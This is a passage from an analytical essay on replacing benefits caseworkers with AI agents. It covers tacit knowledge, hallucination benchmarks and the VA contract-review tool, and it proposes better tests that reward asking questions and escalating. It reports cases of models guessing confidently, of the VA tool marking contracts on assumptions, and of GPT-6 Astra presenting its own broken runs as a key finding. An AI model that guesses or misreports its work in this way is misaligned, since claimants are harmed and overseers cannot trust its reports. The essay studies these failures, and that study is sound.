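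Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant spread the practices of the best workers, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. Weaker workers' wording became more like that of stronger colleagues, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. The researchers call the change in wording only suggestive, because customers may have brought different questions. But workers stayed faster when the tool was down, which would not have happened if it had only saved them typing. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can pick up some tacit knowledge from records and pass it on.

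A benefits office would find this hard to repeat. The software company had every conversation in writing and usually knew whether it had solved the problem. A caseworker's phone call may leave one line in the file, and the office may never learn whether the decision was right. The company's products were also fairly stable, and the researchers warn that such a tool could promote outdated practices where conditions change quickly.

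The assistant saved time on rare problems as well as common ones, shortening chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the worker answered alone. An office that had replaced its caseworkers would have nobody to answer in those cases.

### Asking people before they leave

Interviews take some hours of an expert's time, but they can turn undocumented knowledge into explanations that an agent can search. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for doing this in the energy sector. The system records experts in several media, uses a language model to organise the material, and lets colleagues ask questions about it. The paper only proposes a way to measure how faithfully the system preserves an expert's knowledge, so it does not show that the approach works.

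An AI agent could also conduct the interviews. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested this in simulated companies, where knowledge about a database table had spread among the employees in fragments. The agent questioned one employee after another and used their answers to choose its next step. It recovered 94.9% of the table's description, and it often succeeded without reaching the employee who first knew the facts.

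That was the easier kind of undocumented knowledge, which people can state when asked. Simulated employees also have no reason to hide a forbidden workaround or resent an interviewer that may replace them. The researchers were starting to use the agent with real staff at the company Kunumi, and reported better documentation as a preliminary result.

Real experts leave things out even when they want to help, as the surgeons did under skilled questioning. An agent might do better if it showed each caseworker her old files and asked why she had closed one flag and pursued another. It could interview everyone in the office this way, which would take human interviewers years.

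### Storing corrections

Once an agent is at work, staff can teach it by correcting it. A reviewer changes a decision and gives the reason, and the agent stores a note to consult next time. OpenAI added a similar memory to its programming agent, Codex, with the model GPT-6 Astra. Codex used to summarise its work whenever a job grew too long for the model to hold at once, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. It can now keep notes throughout the job and search its earlier messages.

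Deciding how widely a correction should apply is hard. Suppose a caseworker tells the agent that Marta, a seasonal hotel worker, owes nothing because the hotel enters the wrong dates. The agent could store this as a fact about Marta, the hotel or all seasonal employers. A note about Marta would not help her colleagues, while one about all seasonal employers might lead the agent to overlook a builder whose men worked while drawing benefit. A note about the hotel would be right until the hotel hired a new payroll clerk. Somebody has to review old notes, and it should be someone who might hear that the clerk has left.

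Corrections also cover only the mistakes that somebody notices. If the agent wrongly refuses a claimant who never complains, it may receive no correction and wrongly refuse the next one too.

### The optimistic case

Together, these routes could give an agent more knowledge than any caseworker has, because it can read the whole archive while a veteran remembers only the files she handled. If it finds that the hotel's staff have set off 100 flags over the years and that 98 of those people owed nothing, it has learned something useful about the hotel's wage records without being told about the clerk. It could run the same search for every employer in the country and might also discover the late December bonuses. An agent that compared thousands of the Pennsylvania hotline's risk scores with the underlying records might have found the software fault that the staff apparently missed.

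An agent also does not retire, and every copy of it can use a stored note at once, for as long as the office keeps the note. A claimant in a remote town could then benefit from what a specialist in the capital worked out, and a new caseworker could ask the agent about it at any hour.

Old records should become more valuable as models improve. If an office keeps ten years of case notes, next year's agent may find a pattern in them that today's agent misses. An agent can also be useful without matching the best caseworker the office has had, because in many offices the alternative is a beginner or an empty post. The customer-support study suggests that beginners are also the people a model can help most.

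This argument is strong when the knowledge leaves traces in the records, but the hotel's 100 flags show why it is much weaker when the knowledge leaves none.

### What the records leave out

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers could automate a task if people could state its rules, so work that relied on judgement and common sense was hard to automate. Autor described two ways round this. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings until it needs little judgement, much as the Dutch cabinet hopes to do by scrapping rules, or they can build machines that infer the rules from examples.

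He reported a worry that machines of the second kind might be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Language models have since learned far more from examples than many people expected in 2014, and the customer-support assistant picked up skills that the people it learned from had not spelled out. The worry about exceptions still applies when the examples leave out what the expert was responding to.

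Caseworkers write down what they expect someone to need, such as the outcome and the evidence an auditor would ask for. They seldom record a check that found no problem. If a caseworker studies a medical certificate and decides it is real, the file may look the same as if nobody had examined the certificate.

Suppose a caseworker phoned the accountant about each of the hotel's 100 flags, and nobody recorded the calls. In two cases, the accountant said that a cook had stayed on into October and so owed some money back. An agent that learned from the outcomes might learn to treat this hotel's flags as harmless and close them all. It would match 98% of the old decisions but miss both overpayments, which the caseworker found only by calling about every flag.

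Records also preserve mistakes. An agent trained on the Michigan unemployment agency's files in 2015, before the agency reversed most of its automated fraud findings, would have learned that people who don't reply are guilty of fraud. Lawsuits by claimants and the agency's review of its findings exposed those errors. Smaller errors rarely get such attention, and the agent would treat them as examples of good work. An office could reduce the risk by training the agent only on decisions it had reinvestigated, but that would leave far fewer examples.

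After the handover, agents also have fewer new human examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even the best support workers followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. They worry that future versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. They saw no such decline during the study, but people were still writing the replies. In an office where agents decide nearly everything, new files would mostly contain the agents' own decisions.

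### How agents fail when they do not know

Robodebt's software could not detect missing information. An AI agent might notice that Marta's hotel closes for the winter, question the December date and write to the accountant. It might also assume that the employer's dates are correct, since most are, and write a well-argued demand for money. Such mistakes are harder to trace than those of a fixed rule. Critics of Robodebt could show what was wrong with averaging and apply the point to thousands of debts, but an agent could guess differently and give different reasons in each file.

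Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when asked factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that admitted ignorance whenever it did not know would score 0%.

| Model | Result published | Hallucination rate |
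|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis. The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at their maximum effort setting.

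A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would answer 580 correctly and about 45 wrongly, and would decline or only partly answer the rest. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 650 correct answers and 175 wrong ones, nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A department that compared only correct answers would choose Opus, but Carbon might suit it better if a false debt does more harm than an unnecessary escalation.

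These percentages measure what a model remembers. They are not error rates for casework, where an agent with the file open can look many things up. But it cannot look up a fact that nobody wrote down, so it has to guess, ask or escalate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that the usual tests encourage guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a mark and "I don't know" never does.

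The rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but guessed more often. If a supplier upgrades the model, an office's agent could therefore guess more often than the version the office tested.

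### What a contract tool did not know about hospitals

In 2025 an AI tool for reviewing contracts filled gaps with guesses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. In February President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, of which the VA has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the review on 17 March for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and wrote the tool the next day. The news organisation ProPublica reported that June that the tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them.

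The tool used older OpenAI models that the VA already had access to, and gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract as "munchable" or not. Its instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary. They also contained nothing about how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

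The model marked contracts for office internet services as munchable because they were too far removed from patient care. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract, it found no details and entered "not found" in every field, but still marked the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text described them as critical safety devices.

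Much of the information the model lacked was written down. A contract officer could have read the rest of the document and looked up the correct value in a public database. Other judgements needed experience with these contracts, such as knowing what support a hospital ward relies on, what prices were normal, and whether the VA had the people to do a job itself. The tool marked more than 500 contracts as work that VA employees could easily take over, although the VA had a hiring freeze. Cary Coglianese, a professor who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that such decisions require a very sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available staff.

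Lavingia had added some corrections to the instructions after earlier runs. According to ProPublica, the only ones that dealt with past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to mark. None concerned a contract it had marked by mistake, so the corrections could only lead it to mark more contracts.

Lavingia said he would never recommend simply following his code's output, and that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it. The VA also described several rounds of review by its own experts. But staff did not always have much chance to share what they knew. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given them only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts the tool marked, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research,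 but it is unclear whether the tool influenced those decisions. ProPublica reported that Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, and that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

The tool was a script with two fixed steps. It could not open the rest of a contract, check a price or ask the officer in charge, all of which a current AI agent could do if the VA gave it access. The case is therefore weak evidence about what today's agents can do, but stronger evidence about how a department might set one up, because Lavingia had very little time and did not know what information the model needed. A better model could ask about the ceiling lifts, but it would get a useful answer only if someone who knew still worked there and could reply in more than 255 characters.

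The VA wants to use AI for casework too. In March 2025 a senior official wrote to DOGE that the department received more than 2 million disability claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. A small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in less than 30 days, and the official hoped to raise this to 30% and then to all but the most complex claims. These figures measure only speed. An agent can process a claim quickly because it found everything it needed, or because it did not realise that a medical record was missing.

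## Why existing tests of agents miss these gaps

Developers usually use benchmarks to test whether an agent is accurate as well as fast, so a department choosing an agent will probably look at benchmark scores first. These scores mostly cover the documented part of a job, because designers have to write down a task and its answer before they can grade an agent on it.

### A shop whose records are always right

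*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, has a typical benchmark design. It simulates an online shop and an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that each task has a written policy the agent must follow, a simulated customer with an identity and a history, and an instruction telling the customer what to ask for. A second language model plays the customer. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, the shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools for looking things up or changing them.

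Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket for a larger size. The agent asks for the order number, looks up the order, checks that the policy allows an exchange, and makes the change. The software then compares the database with the result the designers expected, and the agent succeeds if the two match.

In the test, everything the agent needs is in the policy, the database or the customer's instruction. If the database gives 3 May as the delivery date, that date is correct by definition, because no real jacket exists. A benefits office's wage record can be wrong, because it describes a real cook who may have stopped work months before the date shown.

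The test is still useful for ruling agents out, since an agent that promises refunds the shop's policy forbids is not ready to handle benefit claims. But a high score shows only that an agent can apply written rules to accurate records, and an experienced caseworker's advantage comes mostly from undocumented knowledge.

### Succeeding on every try

Language models can respond differently each time they get the same task, so *τ-bench* introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* tries at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* tries. With three successes in four tries, pass^2 is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

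Pass^3 distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. One agent might always succeed at three quarters of the tasks and always fail at the rest, so its pass^3 is 75%. Another might have a 75% chance of succeeding at each task, so its pass^3 is 42%. An office could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could reach different decisions for two claimants with identical facts.

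*E-Bench* (July 2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks in software products and found large gaps of this kind. The best model, Kimi-K3, solved 88% of tasks in at least one of three tries, but only 59% in all three. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83% and 58%. Running each task only once would have hidden this inconsistency, though newer models may well do better.

However, repeating a test does not reveal a wrong record, because an agent that trusts the hotel's dates could demand money from Marta, the hotel cook, every time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) goes further by altering the conditions and introducing faults, such as failed tools. This is an improvement, but a wrong date looks like any other date and is harder to notice than a failed tool, which often returns an error message.

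### What 1,304 papers left out

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined what a benchmark would need before a public body could rely on it. They took seven established theories, including work on how computers change officials' discretion and how organisations adopt innovations, and looked for requirements that would apply across the public sector. They describe the result as six criteria, but scored papers on five:

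- The tasks should form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data should be realistic, and together they should represent the whole job.
- The work should be specific to the public sector or subject to the same demands.
- The results should include what the agent costs to run.
- The results should show whether the agent treats different groups fairly.

The researchers searched for papers with the terms "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", and analysed 1,304 of them. A language model labelled the papers. To check its labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people on each, and refined the definitions over three rounds.

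No benchmark met all the criteria. About 21% of papers reported cost, 2% reported fairness, and only one reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector. They covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so none dealt with benefits, tax or permits.

There may be more than eight. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their model generally accepted papers more readily than people did, so it was unlikely to miss a complete benchmark. That was true for realism and process, but the model labelled 15% of the checked papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 24% for the human labellers. The main finding is safer because so few papers reported both cost and fairness.

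The study assumes that public-sector tasks are generally well documented, consistently structured and highly repetitive. Chris Schmitz co-wrote both this study and the one on AI-driven surges in government casework, which made a similar assumption. Evidence from real offices supports only part of this assumption. Canada's pay advisers and California's claims processors had plenty of written rules, but a newcomer could not learn either job from them alone, and the Danish caseworkers deliberately kept their most useful categories out of the files. Rystrøm and colleagues themselves cite Lipsky and call for explicit study of how written rules and front-line practice interact.

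A benchmark could appear to meet all five criteria and still miss undocumented knowledge. Its designers could use real claims and a real manual, include every official step, and report cost and fairness, yet take the right answers from closed files. Applying the realism criterion strictly would help, because that criterion also covers the work before and after a decision. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal often criticise too narrow a focus on the decision itself. Such a focus leaves out work like a caseworker's call to a hotel's accountant.

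### Real work with the context supplied

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real jobs. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the human's product with the model's, both unlabelled, and spent over an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. On government tasks, the strongest models came close to matching the professionals.

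The government occupations are compliance officers, administrative services managers, recreation workers, supervisors of police and detectives, and child, family and school social workers. Interviewers who determine eligibility for government programmes are a separate occupation in American labour statistics and are not on the list.

GDPval also excludes tasks in every occupation that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, an organisation's own software or communication between people. Marta's case involves all four. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, which make near parity on government tasks weak evidence about casework.

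They also tested models with less context by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context for itself. The experiment removed directions to information in the files, but a caseworker may also need information that no file contains.

Later benchmarks have not closed this gap. GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks described in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), adds 36 occupations and raises the median number of source files per task from one to six, but somebody still has to supply those files. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they deliberately left government out of their new benchmark because they want to track the fields where the most advanced models will have the greatest effect.

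### Eleven tasks from a research group

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tried to get AI agents to do his job, but they failed every task. His colleagues then built a larger test of 11 tasks from the group's regular work, covering five areas that included graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

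In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including two newer ones. None met the staff standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A department that relied on that index alone would have had no warning of this.

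In Epoch's tests, unlike most benchmarks, the models had to work out for themselves what mattered, and the organisation that would use the work decided whether it was good enough. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. MiDAS made a similar mistake when it treated unanswered questionnaires as evidence of fraud. A benchmark that supplied a finished dataset could not have exposed GPT-6 Astra's error, which lay in how it produced the data.

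The result is weaker evidence about casework than the headline suggests. Epoch had already removed a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so "none" applies only to the harder tasks that remained. The models also did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended research, and much casework is clearly defined. A new employee's context also does not include what a veteran knows, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could replace a veteran.

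ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, tests more of what an office demands than a test based on a shop's returns desk does. Agents have to follow an organisation's rules while their responsibilities change. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). But a simulated office has only the habits and history its designers gave it.

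### Right answers copied from the records

The easiest way to build a casework benchmark would be to take closed files and treat the recorded decisions as correct. This would mark the agent against the same records it reads. If a trainee had followed the manual in Marta's case, the recorded decision would be that she owed money, and an agent that phoned the accountant and cleared her would lose a mark.

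A test that treats past decisions as the correct answers can reward an agent for repeating mistakes. Suppose someone had built such a test in 2015 from the 40,195 fraud findings that Michigan's MiDAS software made without human involvement. The state's unemployment agency later found that 85% of them were wrong. An agent that copied the software would have scored 100%, while one that decided every case correctly would have scored 15%.

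Expert judges, like those who marked GDPval, reduce this danger because they can reject a bad answer even if an office once accepted it. But they get the same files as the model, so a judge who doesn't happen to know the hotel has no reason to doubt the December date either. Showing that the record is wrong takes evidence from outside the file, such as Marta's payslips.

### Exceptions lost in an average

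*τ-bench* includes 115 tasks set in a shop. If a benefits office built a test of that size from randomly chosen files, an exception that occurs in one file in 200 would have a 44% chance of appearing. If it appeared once, missing it would lower the agent's score by less than one percentage point. In an office with a million claims a year, the same exception would affect about 5,000 people.

An average score can also favour the more harmful agent. In a test of 1,000 files, ten of them exceptions, an agent that got every ordinary file right and every exception wrong would score 99%. An agent that recognised all ten exceptions but made small arithmetic mistakes in 15 ordinary files would score 98.5%. The first agent would rank higher, even if its ten mistakes were false fraud findings and the second agent's 15 were errors of a few euros each.

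GDPval's main score, the win rate, has the same weakness because it counts all losses equally. When experts looked again at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes dangerous advice and recommending fraud.

### No credit for asking or escalating

Agents in *τ-bench* can question the customer, and often have to, but they can't call an employer's accountant or ask the colleague who closed last year's flag. An agent that escalates a task with a solution in the database fails, just as it would for making the wrong change. GDPval gives the model everything in one request and allows no questions. Even in Epoch's test, the agent had no one to ask about the limit in the pilot experiment, whereas a new employee who was unsure could have asked somebody.

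Such scoring rewards guessing. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, so the scoring method affects which one looks best. Suppose one agent decides all 100 files in a test and gets 90 right. Another decides 88, gets 87 right and escalates the other 12. A benchmark that counts only correct decisions ranks the first agent higher, although it would issue ten wrong decisions and the second only one.

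## Building a test from what experienced staff know

An office that still has experienced caseworkers can build a test that rewards an agent for asking. The office would collect the exceptions its staff know about, turn each one into a pair of test cases, assign a score to every kind of response, and estimate how many exceptions the staff failed to mention. Each method is established in psychology, AI research or software engineering. Combining them to test casework agents is a new proposal, and no government appears to have tried it.

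### Asking, watching and reading old files

If an office asks a caseworker to list every exception she knows, it will probably get a short list, much as the surgeons recalled less than half of a procedure without prompting. The critical decision method instead takes an expert back through one real case. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, he and two colleagues developed it in 1988 while studying fire commanders for the US Army. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four rounds of questioning. With the caseworker who cleared Marta, the hotel cook, they might go like this:

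1. The caseworker picks a difficult case that she decided herself and tells the story from start to finish.
2. The interviewer tells it back to her. She corrects the mistakes, and together they draw a timeline of the turning points.
3. The interviewer asks about each turning point: "What were you looking at when you began to doubt the date?" "Did it remind you of another case?" "What else did you think of doing?"
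4. The interviewer changes the facts: "What would a new colleague have done?" "What if the hotel had stayed open all winter?"

The fourth round is especially useful here, because the answer to a "what if" question is already most of a second test case.

People forget, and they may give a better reason for a decision than the one they had at the time. Telling the story back to them catches some memory errors. Brown and colleagues stress that the method does not try to establish whether the expert decided correctly. A test needs correct answers, so the office has to confirm them with other evidence, such as Marta's payslips.

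Guidelines cited by Brown and colleagues call for at least three to five experts. That may be enough to learn how caseworkers read a wage record, but if only one person knows about the December bonuses, the office has to interview that person. Applied cognitive task analysis is a quicker method, which makes it easier to reach everybody. The caseworker spends 10 to 30 minutes dividing a task into three to seven steps, then gives examples of how the difficult steps require experience. A benefits office could ask, "When did your own judgement differ from what the computer showed?"

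Some steps are so habitual that nobody mentions them in an interview. An observer at the caseworker's desk would see her open last year's file and could ask, "What made you look there?" or "What did you just check that you won't write down?" *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* combined observation with interviews. It asked anaesthesia staff to reflect on scenarios built from observations in operating theatres, instead of on a remembered emergency. The review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* reports that such combinations are common in health research. But an observer who comes in June will miss the flags that arrive every February, and staff may avoid a forbidden workaround while a stranger is watching.

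Old files can fill some of these gaps. An appeal file contains a disputed decision and often new evidence. California publishes its decisions on food-aid appeals, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) used 50 of them to test software that checks whether an agency's explanation agrees with the law. An office could add near misses, wrong decisions that somebody caught before they took effect. For each file, it would ask what the judge or colleague knew that the first caseworker didn't. But appeals rarely concern mistakes in a claimant's favour, and many near misses leave no record.

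### One cook, two hotels

An agent can get a single test case right for the wrong reason. AI researchers reduce this problem with contrast sets, groups of nearly identical questions with different right answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten existing language tests. One question asked whether a sentence about two dogs matched a photograph, and changing "two" to "three" made the sentence false. Models did up to 25% worse on the altered questions than on the originals, which suggests they had partly relied on shortcuts. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly.

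An office could do the same with Marta's case by inventing a second cook, whose hotel is beside a railway station and stays open all year. The agent would get the same manual in both cases, and the files would differ only in the employer's name and address, a difference a veteran would notice at once.

| | Seaside hotel | Station hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Wage record | €15,000, 1 January to 31 December | €15,000, 1 January to 31 December |
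| Benefit claim | From 1 October | From 1 October |
| Reply to the office's letter | None | None |
| Payslips, if the agent asks for them | €3,000 a month, May to September | €1,250 a month, January to December |
| Right decision | No overpayment | Benefit overpaid from October to December |

An agent that trusts the wage record will be right about the station hotel and wrong about Marta. One that has learned that hotels always report the wrong dates will make the opposite mistake. An agent must get both cases right to pass, and the reliable way to do that is to ask for the payslips. In a third version, the seaside hotel could keep its cook on into October, to catch an agent that recognises the hotel and closes the flag without checking.

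The test therefore needs somebody for the agent to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes such a person in its tests of programming and database queries. It removes three to five necessary facts from each task and gives the agent a simulated colleague, played by a language model, who supplies a missing fact only if the agent asks about that fact specifically. Marta's simulated accountant could work the same way. If the agent asked only whether the annual total was right, the accountant would truthfully say yes. Some people caught up in Robodebt also confirmed that their own annual totals were right, but this did not help them.

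Trinh and colleagues also check that each task measures what they intend, accepting it only if models almost always fail without the missing facts and at least one model usually succeeds with them. A benefits office could similarly run its pair once with the payslips already in the file. An agent that still got the answer wrong would have trouble with the rules or the arithmetic, which asking for missing information would not fix.

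In other pairs, the right answer should stay the same. For example, the office could change only a claimant's name to check for the kind of racial bias found among Florida's welfare managers. The office also needs to check the experts' habits. If caseworkers suggest a test case based on an unlawful workaround, such as the relaxed job-search rule for Lene, the office can't mark the workaround as correct, but it could use the case to see whether the agent asks a human to review a penalty that is likely to do harm.

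Gardner and colleagues needed about a week of one person's work to produce 1,000 altered questions for many of their tests. Casework pairs would take much longer, since each one needs a simulated accountant or doctor and a confirmed answer. The office should keep some pairs hidden from the agent's supplier. Even then, Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but can't prove that it has one.

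### What each response should cost

The main ways an agent can respond to Marta's file are deciding correctly, asking a useful question, escalating the case, and making a confident error. A question is useful if the answer could change the decision, as the payslips could. If a test penalised only errors, an agent could get a perfect score by escalating every file, which would leave the caseworkers with all their work.

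*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) avoids this by assigning a cost to both errors and escalations. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right, a wrong decision costs *w*, and an escalation costs *e*. Deciding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the agent should escalate when that is more than *e*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *e*/*w*. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should decide only when it is at least 75% sure, and if an error costs 20 times as much, the threshold rises to 95%.

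For a benefits office, the prices might be 0 points for a correct decision, 1 for each question, 5 for an escalation and 50 for a confident error. Take a test of 90 ordinary files and ten exceptions arranged as five pairs. Four imaginary agents all know how to handle the ordinary files:

| Agent | Ordinary files | Exceptions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Never asks or escalates | 90 right | 5 right, 5 wrong | 250 |
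| Escalates everything | 90 escalated | 10 escalated | 500 |
| Escalates only the exceptions | 90 right | 10 escalated | 50 |
| Asks one question about each exception | 90 right | 10 right | 10 |

The agent that never asks gets only one case in each pair right, by luck, so it passes no pairs, even though it decides 95% of the files correctly. Escalating everything has the highest total penalty here, but it would have a lower total than never asking if each error carried a penalty of 200 points. The ranking depends on the penalties, so the office should set them before it sees any results. It may also want to set a higher penalty for a false accusation of fraud than for an overpayment of a few euros.

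Some escalations are necessary. In a few test cases, the accountant should not answer, so that the agent's best response is to pass the file to a person. The agent would still lose 5 points, because a caseworker has to spend time on the file, but it would lose more on average by guessing.

The test must also penalize irrelevant questions. Trinh and colleagues use a stricter measure, the harmonic mean of the share of missing facts an agent obtains and the share of its questions that are relevant. The score is low if either share is low. An agent that obtained 80% of the facts by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%.

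In their spring 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks within three tries when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to work out what to ask. Under the second condition, none of the four models completed even 10% of the programming tasks. Newer models may well do better, since how often models ask has changed quickly before. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gave AI assistants an average score of 24% for asking clarifying questions, while the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. One older model asked less often when almost anything was added to the request, such as a word limit, so an office should test an agent with the exact instructions it will have at work.

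DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models differ widely in when they escalate. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to decide for itself once that figure passed about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B usually escalated whatever the figure. A model's size did not predict its behaviour. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice by that measure 87% of the time, up from 65%. These are older and mostly small models, and few real files come with a reliable estimate of accuracy. But the experiment suggests that an office should tell its agent how much worse an error is than an escalation, as well as using that ratio to score it.

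### Exceptions that nobody listed

Suppose the office asks two groups of experts, working separately, to list every exception they know. The first group lists 60 and the second lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different exceptions. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many exceptions both groups missed.

Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch some deer, mark them and let them go, then see how many in a second catch have marks. In the office, the second group listed 30 of the first group's 60 exceptions, or half. If it also found half of all the exceptions that exist, its list of 50 implies a total of 100. The formula for this capture-recapture estimate is

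total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

About 20 exceptions are therefore on neither list. This is a rough figure, because even if the method's assumptions held, chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 90 to 120. The office also has to judge whether two differently worded entries describe the same exception. If it counted 25 matches instead of 30, the estimated total would rise to 120.

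The main problem is that the formula treats every exception as equally easy to remember. Both groups are likely to list the hotel that causes trouble each February, and both may forget something that last happened six years ago. This makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. Exceptions that nobody in the office can see, like the fraudulent claims that California's staff had little chance to notice, don't affect the estimate. If there were 50 of these, the two lists wouldn't change and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150.

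The estimate can also be too high. If one group handled hotels and the other handled building firms, their lists would overlap very little, even if together they knew nearly everything. Each group should therefore include people from every part of the office.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document or program, according to the review *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method using NASA professionals' inspections of documents with known faults. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some faults to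 be harder to find than others, were typically wrong by 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports underestimates and proposes correcting them with a factor based on experience.

A benefits office with enough experienced staff would do better with four or five separate groups than with two. Even then, it should treat the estimated number of missing exceptions as a minimum. An estimate of 20 is a good reason to keep interviewing, and the office shouldn't stop just because the estimate is zero.

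### How many cases are enough

By design, the pairs contain far more exceptions than the office's normal work, so an agent's score on them doesn't show its error rate on that work. To estimate that rate, the office needs a random sample of real files whose right answers it has confirmed. Invented files may also be too easy. Briand and colleagues describe an older method in which software testers planted artificial faults and counted how many they found. They also report a critic's objection that planted faults are much easier to spot than natural ones.

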